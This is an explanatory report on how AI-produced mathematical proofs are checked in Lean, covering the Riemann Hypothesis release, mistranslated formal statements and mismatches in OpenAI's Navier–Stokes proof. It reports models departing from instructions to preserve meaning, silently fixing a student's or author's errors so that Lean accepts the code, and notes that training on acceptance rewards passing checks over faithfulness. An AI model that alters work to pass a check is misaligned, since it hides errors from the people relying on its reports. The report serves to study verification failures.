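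The proof is also about con-leche's source code, not the machine code that Lean's compiler produces from it, so a compiler bug could make the running program behave differently. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. For compiler bugs to make both programs accept a false proof, Lean's compiler and Rust's would both have to introduce errors that affect the checking of that proof.

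Carneiro has a longer-running project to verify lean4lean. At the time of the Collatz disproof, his consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed the bug. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

### The Riemann Hypothesis release

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena, as a guide to claims that someone has checked a theorem in Lean. With the OpenAI manuscripts in mind, he asks four questions. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had yet answered all four.

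Alpöge posted his note on 20 November. He began serious work on the problem on 6 October, reached the breakthrough on 15 November and had a more general result the next day, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The approach builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. In the note, Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

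Alpöge was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and he took his description of them from a machine-written summary. A machine-generated draft of the full argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. He considered it unreadable and released only the Lean code, so the case for the proof rested entirely on Lean.

Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, had a financial interest in the result because its shares began trading the week it was announced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it. Anyone with a large enough computer could still check the code without relying on him or the company.

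The target was `RiemannHypothesis`, a definition Loeffler and Stoll had written for Mathlib. Under this definition, every complex zero s of the Riemann zeta function must have real part ½, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes s = 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean requires one. Alpöge's main file contains a theorem with exactly this statement and four other theorems.

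Andrew Sutherland began checking the code on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the results up to 22:05 UTC that evening.

| Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Replaying every file through Lean's kernel | No rejections |
| 19:05 | nanoda on the full export | Accepted, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
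| 21:19 | con-leche on the full export | Accepted, after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | con-leche's comparison with a separate challenge file | All five theorems match |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean on every file | Accepted, five files only with a higher step limit |

The five theorems use only the standard axioms, so none of them depends on `sorry` or on compiled computation. Sutherland also compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, which rules out a modified library.

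The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one of its inductive types. A newer version of con-leche supported the type and accepted the proof. A verified checker's guarantee covers only the proofs it accepts, and the checker may be unable to process a valid proof.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered Buzzard's four questions. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Comparator and con-leche had each confirmed that the proved theorem matched Mathlib's statement, using a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Several checkers had accepted the export, including con-leche, con-ron and Lean's official kernel.

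The records differ on whether all the kernel checks had finished. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news article, reported that Sutherland's own run of the official kernel on the full export and his full Comparator run were both still going on 22 November. A day later, Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reported that all the kernels had accepted the proof. Someone else may have finished these checks first. The discrepancy matters little, because the official kernel had already replayed every compiled file on Sutherland's machine.

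Claude's role in the checking might cause more concern, since Claude helped find the proof, wrote con-leche, and helped Sutherland run the checks with Claude Code. But nanoda and Lean's kernel give the same answer no matter who runs them, so their results count for more than three opinions from Claude would. Sutherland also published the export so that others could repeat the runs. The con-leche run takes about 50 GB of memory and less than four minutes on a machine like his. Compiling Anthropic's smaller proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had been harder to repeat. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he couldn't comment on the code until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 500 GB.

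Several of the checks read the same export, which remains a weakness. If Lean's export tool changed a definition in the same way in both the proof and the challenge file, comparing the two would not reveal the change. The checks on the compiled files offer some protection because they don't use the export. According to Xataka, Sutherland told Scientific American that the probability of a problem was "approximately zero". Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reported that James Maynard had told The New York Times before the certification that he was "98 or 99 percent certain".

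The certified result is narrower than some headlines suggested. It covers the Riemann Hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not the wider versions also called the generalised Riemann Hypothesis. No serious objection to the formal proof seems to have appeared by early December. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

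## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

None of Sutherland's checks could establish that Alpöge's main theorem was the Riemann Hypothesis. People had to read Mathlib's definition to establish that. A kernel can't test statement faithfulness because it receives only a formal statement and a formal proof, not the informal claim. Someone could describe the claim's meaning in Lean, but that description would be another formal statement, which a person would also have to compare with the claim.

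### A short proof of the twin prime conjecture

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs, and nobody has proved it. Put another way, for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. In Lean:

```lean
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime := by
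  sorry
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". Suppose that a model translates the conjecture but writes an arrow, which means "if … then", in place of the first ∧:

```lean
theorem twin_primes_wrong :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime := by
  intro n
  use 0
  intro h
  exact absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
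```

The theorem is now that for every n there is a p such that, if p exceeds n, then p and p + 2 are prime. An if-then claim is true whenever its first part is false, so any p that doesn't exceed n works. The proof chooses p = 0, assumes that 0 exceeds n, and gets a contradiction from the library's theorem that no natural number is below 0.

Lean accepts this proof. It contains no `sorry` and uses no unusual axioms, and the independent checkers would accept it too. Comparator would reject it only if the challenge file contained the correct version of the statement.

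It is easy to write → instead of ∧ here because → is correct in a similar statement. A claim about every p greater than n has the form ∀ p, p > n → …, whereas a claim that some such p exists needs ∧. In this case the mistake is noticeable because nobody expects a four-line proof of a famous open problem, but a four-line proof of an obscure lemma would look normal.

### Contradictions and conventions

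A translator can also make the hypotheses contradict one another. The sides a, b and c of a triangle satisfy a + b > c, b + c > a and c + a > b. If someone reverses all three inequalities, they add up to 2(a + b + c) < a + b + c, which is impossible for positive lengths. No triangle satisfies these hypotheses, so a prover could use them to prove that every triangle has a side of length 100.

Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division drops the remainder, so 1/2 = 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, gives the example of a question that asks for the value of 1/2 × 2. The answer is 0 if Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and 1 if it treats them as fractions. Lean also defines division by zero as 0, so x = 0 satisfies 1/x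 = 0 in Lean, although no real number does in ordinary mathematics.

Mathlib has a similar convention for matrices, setting the inverse to the zero matrix when none exists. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on textbook statements, including one that says a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. A reader understands that all the matrices must have inverses, but the model's translation left this out. The set containing only the zero matrix then satisfies every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity, so the translated statement is false, though one of its three reviewers gave it ten out of ten.

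### How often translations are wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave eight systems 227 statements from four university textbooks to translate into Lean. The most successful system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search the library and read Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled, meaning that Lean found no errors in how they were written. Two model judges accepted 131 of these. Three people reviewed the other 67, and a majority of them found a real error in 54. So at least 27% of the compiled translations were wrong, and probably slightly more, because an expert who examined 70 of the accepted ones rejected 3.

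Lean's error messages were partly responsible. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The messages led to many more good translations, but the number that compiled and that the judges did not accept also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing until an error goes away may remove part of the statement's meaning in the process.

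*LeanSide* (2026) reports the same effect in a system that translates steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases a student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix before a multiplication, which made the product undefined. Lean rejected the literal translation, and the model then corrected the student's error to produce a version that Lean would accept, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. This failure is especially serious because it hides the mistakes that the tool is supposed to find.

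Newer models do much better on textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and over 94% of their translations compiled. Two other model runs reviewed the translations the judge rejected and found one real error for Astra and three for Opus. These are minimum figures, because nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted. Both models may have seen the textbooks in training, and Opus took part in reviewing its own work.

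People make these mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in the miniF2F problem set. Most of the problems were also easier in Lean than in the original. People had been using the set since 2021, but *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that in April 2025 they were still finding theorems in it that nobody could prove.

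For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand, and their team reviewed each translation in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the files, which revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50. For another 7 papers, the audit showed that the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as written. One of these theorems bounds a probability using the logarithm of a certain size. If the size is 1, the logarithm is 0, and the bound fails because the probability is positive. Most of the missing assumptions were similarly trivial, and experts would supply them without noticing.

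| Statements | Translated by | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, contest problems | People | About 40% |
| Theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* | People, with human review | 11 of 50 |
| Formal Conjectures, sample from its first release | Contributors, with human review | 14 of 100 |
| Textbook statements | GPT-5.2 agent | 54 of 198 |
| Textbook statements | GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 214 |
| Textbook statements | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 218 |

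The table doesn't show that models now translate better than people. The *Annals* theorems are harder to state. The audits of human work also covered every statement, while the review of the two newest models covered only those a judge had rejected. Browning and colleagues also chose the easier papers. Of the 207 that the journal published in the period, they rated 130 at difficulty 3 or more on a five-point scale, mostly because Mathlib lacks the definitions, and they translated only three of those 130. A model that translates such a theorem has to write new definitions, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. The textbook test didn't allow new definitions.

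Only some errors make a theorem easier to prove. Of the 14 faulty statements in the Formal Conjectures sample, 7 had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, 4 were impossible to prove, and 3 were weaker than intended. The weaker ones are the most dangerous for someone relying on a proof, because a prover can succeed on them.

The project's contributors have also classified 291 mistranslations that they fixed. In 140 of these, the translator misrepresented the text, for example by leaving out a hypothesis or, as with the twin primes, using the wrong connective. Another 103 came from Lean's conventions for numbers and operations, and 9 from misplaced brackets and similar slips. The remaining 39 were partly or wholly due to the source, which left a convention unstated or contained an error. Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes for the same collection,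 so the classification may be incomplete.

### Erdős problems with easy answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, often in a sentence or two, and Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. They have become a popular target for AI systems. Their brevity makes it easy to prove something that Erdős didn't mean.

Problem 728 concerns the divisibility of factorials, and the website's wording of it was vague. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a contributor named Barreto first obtained a proof of one version, but it wasn't clear whether Erdős had meant this version. Forum participants on the website then identified a stronger version as the intended one. On 5 January 2026 Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the stronger version, and the prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof of it. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem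 Solving* (2026) still calls the original problem ambiguous and says the result answers a strengthened formulation.

Omitting two words makes problem 918 trivial. The problem asks for an enormous infinite graph that needs enormously many colours, although each of its subgraphs of a certain smaller infinite size needs at most countably many. One of the two sources omits "at most", so each such subgraph must need infinitely many colours. But deleting all the edges of one leaves a subgraph of the same size that needs only one colour. No graph can satisfy the condition, so the answer is trivially no. Commenters on the website noticed this, and AlphaProof found another trivial solution for a draft in which subgraphs had to keep their edges.

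A faulty statement doesn't always spoil the proof. The Lean version of problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis, which made the theorem weaker. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so people could delete the hypothesis and keep the proof.

### Testing a translation

A person who doesn't read Lean can have a model translate the formal statement back into English, as project captains do on Prove2Me. But *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this translation can hide an error in the formal statement. A model that recognises the faulty twin prime statement as an attempt at the conjecture may write that there are infinitely many twin primes. A literal translation would keep the "if", but the reader would still have to notice its effect.

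Several models can also translate the claim independently. If the translations differ, a person knows where to look, although the difference may be harmless or come from an ambiguity in the original claim. Even if they agree, the models may have made the same mistake or resolved an ambiguity in the same wrong way.

Two translations can look different and still be equivalent, which a prover can sometimes show by deriving each from the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations. In each pair, an expert had confirmed one translation and the judges had accepted the other. The provers established equivalence for 113 pairs, including all 46 that were essentially the same text but only 67 of the 137 that were written differently. When a prover fails, the two statements may not be equivalent, or the proof may just be hard to find. For the twin primes, deriving the correct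 version from the faulty one would require proving the conjecture itself.

A successful proof of equivalence can also be misleading. Any two provable statements are logically equivalent, because each can be proved without using the other. For example, "there are infinitely many primes" is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. The procedure Zhang and colleagues used therefore also checks that each derivation uses the statement it starts from.

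The same precaution applies when people test a statement by deriving known consequences from it. The twin prime conjecture implies that there are infinitely many primes, but Lean can prove that without the conjecture, so the test is informative only if the derivation uses the conjecture. The correct version immediately gives a prime above any given n, whereas the faulty one gives only a number that is prime if it exceeds n, which is not enough to complete the derivation.

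Testing small cases is a good way to expose bad definitions. An early version of one entry in Formal Conjectures defined a polynomial as having odd coefficients if its coefficient at every power of x was odd. In Lean, the coefficients above a polynomial's degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Testing it on x + 1 would have revealed the problem. The collection now contains 2,144 test statements, many of which check definitions in this way. Such tests find errors only in the cases that somebody thinks to try. They can also raise false alarms, because some questions are meant only for sufficiently large numbers even if the source doesn't say so.

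Running a prover on the statement is a more thorough test. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly have AlphaProof try to prove and disprove the open problems, and when they inspect its successes, they mostly find mistranslations. This test would expose the faulty twin prime statement immediately, but it wouldn't expose a statement that differs from the intended one and is just as hard. A proof doesn't show that the statement is the intended one either. By 2 October, provers had proved 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements, which shows that those 40 are true but not that they are as strong as the published theorems.

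### Models as judges of meaning

The easiest test is to show a model the original statement and its formal translation and ask whether they match. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least nine points out of ten. On a random sample of 59 statements translated by another system, this rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 54 times. The reviewers judged 96% of the translations it accepted to be correct. Gemini added little as a second judge, since it accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

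The rule was less reliable when it rejected a translation. As with graders of proofs, the reliability of a rejection depends on how many of the translations are bad. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time is right in 79% of its rejections if 30% of the translations are bad, but in only 8% if 1% are. Something similar happened with Astra and Opus, where the judge rejected 54 translations and the review found real errors in only 4. Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. On the sample of 59, pairs of reviewers agreed between 76% and 91% of the time.

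More detailed instructions don't remove the need for judgement. *Fyan* (2026) describes an audit in which a model compares the informal and formal statements piece by piece, with a list of harmless rewordings that it may accept. On 300 statements with carefully rechecked labels, the audit missed 46 mismatches. In each case, the model's output identified a difference but classified it as a permitted rewording.

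Most of these judges have also been tested on easy material. *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier work on measuring faithfulness used olympiad or undergraduate mathematics and ignored definitions, and it provides a test set of 200 graduate-level statements and definitions. The *Annals* audit is more encouraging about research mathematics. Its prompt asked the models to test special cases in Lean and to look for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs. People then reviewed the models' warnings, which were useful because someone could check each one.

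### The Navier–Stokes announcement

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force such as gravity. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

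Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem in 2000. It lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them is a solution. Under A and B, a flow with no external force always stays smooth. Under C and D, a smooth flow can break down, and a smooth external force is allowed. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its example, the fluid is at rest at time 0, and a smooth force sets it moving so that its speed becomes infinite at time 1 while its total energy stays finite.

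OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the main source for how the system did this. The company started on 1 September, giving versions A and B of the problem to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. During the search, people moved agents over from other problems and used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to pass the most useful ideas from one group to another.

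Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, attributes the idea of using a force to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI took up this method after hearing about his work with Alpöge on a related problem. OpenAI denied that their work had influenced its proof.

Anyone can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force it requires, but that force usually becomes infinite too. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, and the terms on the left side of the equation cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. Lei and Ren (2026) call the result a major advance in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and they completed a readable account of the argument in November with *Finite-Time Blowup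 for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. Whether such written accounts match the Lean proof is a separate question.

### A correct translation of a disputed problem

After the announcement, a reader of the Computational Complexity blog suggested that if the Lean proof was invalid, a mistranslated problem was a more likely cause than a bug in Lean. There is good evidence against a mistranslation. OpenAI used the formal statement from Formal Conjectures and, according to that project's paper, changed only technical details such as imports and notation, so people unconnected with the proof wrote the statement. The error rate in the project's sample means this evidence isn't enough alone, but the critics of the result haven't claimed that the Lean theorem differs from the official one.

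They object to the external force. Most specialists had worked on the problem without one, because they want to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled, but told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that "the most important problem is unsolved". Córdoba disagrees that a force is unnatural, because every fluid we know of is subject to one.

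This differs from the twin prime mistake, where a careful comparison would have shown that the formal statement departed from the informal one. Comparing OpenAI's Lean theorem with option C reveals no error, because the official text allows the force. This case also differs from Erdős problem 728, where the wording was vague but people could work out what was meant. Fefferman's text is explicit, but specialists disagree about how much the forced version matters, and checking the formal statement against the text cannot resolve that disagreement.

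A system that may choose between several versions will tend to solve the easiest one. OpenAI reported success only on the versions with a force, and its method may not extend to the others. In OpenAI's construction, the flow averaged around its axis grows no faster than certain rates, and in a shrinking core the flow is perfectly symmetric around that axis. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) prove in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that a flow with both features can't develop this singularity if the force is real analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. A force of zero and uniform gravity are both analytic.

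The proof uses the fact that an analytic function's values in a small region determine its values elsewhere. An analytic force makes the velocity analytic at every moment before the supposed singularity. Since the flow is perfectly symmetric in the core, it must then be symmetric in the whole surrounding region. Constantin and colleagues show that a symmetric flow with the given growth rates keeps a bounded speed. The argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's force, which is smooth but not analytic. That force is zero outside a bounded region, which is impossible for a nonzero analytic force.

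Howlett reports that OpenAI's method can therefore never work without a contrived force. The theorem is slightly narrower, since it doesn't rule out a related construction whose core isn't perfectly symmetric or whose speed grows faster. Constantin and colleagues also took the two features from OpenAI's manuscript and don't claim to have verified its proof. According to Howlett, specialists now have to consider that the equations may break down only when an external force acts on the fluid, a possibility few had thought about before.

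## Does a checked formal proof show that the written argument is right?

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in two versions on the same day: a 166-page paper for people to read and a formalisation in Lean. Lean checked only the code, though a reader could easily conclude that it had checked the paper too, because OpenAI describes the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Argument faithfulness is whether the code follows the paper's reasoning, and in October 2026 three mathematicians showed that some parts of the code do not.

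Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In one, a model uses a written proof to find a Lean proof of a formal statement already known to be faithful. The model succeeds when Lean accepts a proof without `sorry` or extra axioms. In the other, the model translates the whole text and has to preserve the meaning of every definition, lemma and proof. Only the second task can confirm that a written argument is right, and it is much harder.

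### A wrong proof of a true inequality

Their first example is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof claims that the polynomial has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, and therefore equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². It then concludes that the polynomial is never negative because neither factor is.

At x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1, so the factorisation is wrong. The last step is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. A user gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a correct proof with the double root at 1, where it belongs. A proof of that kind might look like this:

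```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The `have` line states the correct factorisation. `ring` would fail on the user's factorisation, so no faithful translation of the written proof can compile. Someone who checks only whether Lean accepted the code could conclude that the written proof had passed.

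A correct proof can also change when it is translated into Lean. For example, if A is a real symmetric matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, so that the sum becomes a sum of squared eigenvalues. Astra's Lean proof instead wrote the sum as the total of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ and used symmetry to turn each product into a square. Both proofs are correct, but Lean never checked the change of basis, which is the step a student would find hardest.

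### Why acceptance favours repairs

A model that formalises a proof usually works as most provers do, by proposing, checking and revising in a loop. Bastounis and colleagues point out that nothing in this loop compares the formal proof with the written one. If the written argument contains a false step, every faithful version fails the check, so the loop ends only when the model departs from the text or the budget runs out. Even if the written argument is correct, the model may take another route because it is easier to formalise. Reinforcement learning that rewards only acceptance also favours proofs that pass the check, whether or not they follow the text.

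As provers improve, a checked formal proof becomes weaker evidence that the written argument is right. Suppose that half of the written arguments for some true theorems are correct, and that a model formalises all of these. If it can find its own proof for only 10% of the theorems with wrong arguments, about 91% of the accepted formal proofs come from correct written arguments. If it can find its own proof for 90% of them, the figure falls to about 53%. When a weak prover fails to formalise an argument, the failure can warn the writer that something is wrong, but a strong prover may prove the theorem another way and leave the mistake unnoticed.

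### Four derivatives or five

The first mismatch in OpenAI's proof concerns an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which is about undoing a derivative. Take a smooth function F of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeats with period 1 in each and has average zero. Let N be the derivative in a fixed direction,

N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂.

Then N⁻¹F is the function with average zero that gives F when we apply N to it. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order m takes. The estimate in the paper is

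‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

while the closest Lean theorem amounts to

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The constants C and K may depend on m but not on F. To control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean code uses m + 5.

The reason is how each version adds up waves. Fourier analysis splits F into waves, one for each pair k = (k₁, k₂) of whole numbers. Undoing N divides the wave for k by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number is zero only when k is, but it can be as small as about 1/|k|, so the division can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives can enlarge it by another factor of |k|ᵐ. If we can bound m + 4 derivatives of F, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so after both operations they still shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³. The sum of these terms over all pairs k is finite, which gives the estimate. The Lean code instead uses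 a general lemma for terms of size 1/|k|⁴, so it needs a bound on one more derivative of F.

The paper's argument for four extra derivatives looks sound, so this mismatch is probably a convenience in the Lean code rather than an error in the paper. But the Lean estimate is strictly weaker, so the Lean check doesn't justify applying the paper's version to a function with only m + 4 derivatives.

### A different proof of the pressure bound

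The second mismatch goes further, because both the bound and the reasoning behind it change. It occurs in a proof that two solutions of the same fluid problem must have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between the two velocities and π the difference between the two pressures. The proof uses a weight χ that is 1 inside a ball of radius R and falls smoothly to zero further out. It has to show that the pressure contributes little in the region where the weight changes. The paper has

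|∫ π w · ∇χ| ≤ (C/R) [(B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)],

and the Lean code has

|∫ π w · ∇χ| ≤ C [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)].

B measures how large w is near the ball, and A measures how steeply w varies there. The Lean bound involves A, but the paper's does not. Another inequality in the paper shows that B can't be large unless A is, but nothing bounds A in terms of B, so the paper's version doesn't follow from the Lean version in this way.

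Both proofs calculate the pressure from the velocity using Riesz transforms, which are operators from Fourier analysis. The paper cites a theorem that these operators increase a function's size by at most a constant factor, where size is measured by the L^(3/2) norm. The Lean proof instead uses the L² norm, another measure of size, for which the corresponding fact is much easier to prove. To get to the L² norm, it bounds a function in terms of its derivative, which introduces A into the bound.

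Bastounis and colleagues add a footnote showing that a statement can be true even if its written proof is wrong. The paper's bound is meant to show that w is zero. If w is zero, both sides of the paper's inequality are zero, so the inequality holds. So if the Lean code proves uniqueness for the same pairs of solutions, the paper's bound is true, but Lean has still not checked the paper's argument for it.

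### What the mismatches change

The theorem itself is unaffected. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Lean accepted a proof of it and that Hansen believes the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

The Lean code gives less support to the paper's lemmas than to its final theorem. It supports a lemma only if it proves the same statement or a stronger one, and even then the paper's proof of the lemma may be wrong. The final theorem may not need a lemma to be as strong as the paper states it, but other mathematicians often borrow a lemma or a technique without needing the theorem. Someone who adapts the pressure argument to another equation has to check it as carefully as if there were no Lean code.

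The Lean code shows that the paper's conclusion is true, and so is every lemma in the paper that matches one in the code. Bastounis and colleagues therefore seem to go slightly too far when they write that we can learn nothing about the written proof's correctness from the formal proof's. But the code can't replace a careful reading of the paper.

Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, reports that Hansen said, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," and added that they were not calling it correct either. The headline's "proof error" is therefore a stronger claim than Hansen's.

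Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch and that the team found it only after two weeks of detailed checking. The company told Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is plausible and does not undermine the theorem, but the paper needs its own review wherever the two proofs differ.

That review was far from complete in the autumn. Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University told Science News in September that he did not think anyone had fully verified the paper (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). By mid-October, several groups of experts thought the proof took a different route from the earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa that it appeared to follow. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, which relies on Scientific American, reports that when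 OpenAI published the result, it seems not to have fully understood what its model had done.

Nobody in the Lean community seems to have published a detailed reply to Bastounis and colleagues. Kevin Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. People who formalise proofs often change them, which could be a defence of OpenAI, but Hales's team said openly that it had changed the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

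### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about why translation is hard, starting from a textbook passage with a hidden assumption. The book lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. For one of these polynomials, p, the author defines n₀ as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n₀ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

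The identity is trivial, but it is meaningful only if n₀ exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, n₀ does not exist, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A direct translation therefore makes n₀ equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the identity. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation because the original passage had no meaning.

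To avoid the mistake, a translator has to know whether n₀ exists. The theorem is that if k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial on the list, even if it can look up whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem).

The proof uses a known result to turn each program into a polynomial p, where p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. Then n₀ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. The perfect source can answer the question for any single input, but to conclude that n₀ does not exist, an algorithm would need to know that the program stops on infinitely many inputs, with no exceptions.

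The researchers obtain problems at every higher level of a standard hierarchy of difficulty by using definitions that alternate "for every" and "there is" more often. They call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem" in the sense that no finite level of the hierarchy covers all of these problems.

The result depends on strong assumptions about the translator. For every passage of this kind, it must either produce a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. A more cautious translator could reject the passage until somebody proves that n₀ exists, as a good referee would. It would reject some meaningful passages, but it would never accept an undefined number. Another option is to add the existence of n₀ as an explicit hypothesis. This changes what the author wrote, but it lets readers see what is missing.

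We also can't infer from a worst-case result how often translations fail. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, yet people regularly prove that particular programs do. The mismatches in OpenAI's proof don't involve an undecidable question, since anyone who finds the two estimates can compare the numbers, four and five. And the theorem is about whether a passage has any meaning, which is closer to statement faithfulness than to argument faithfulness.

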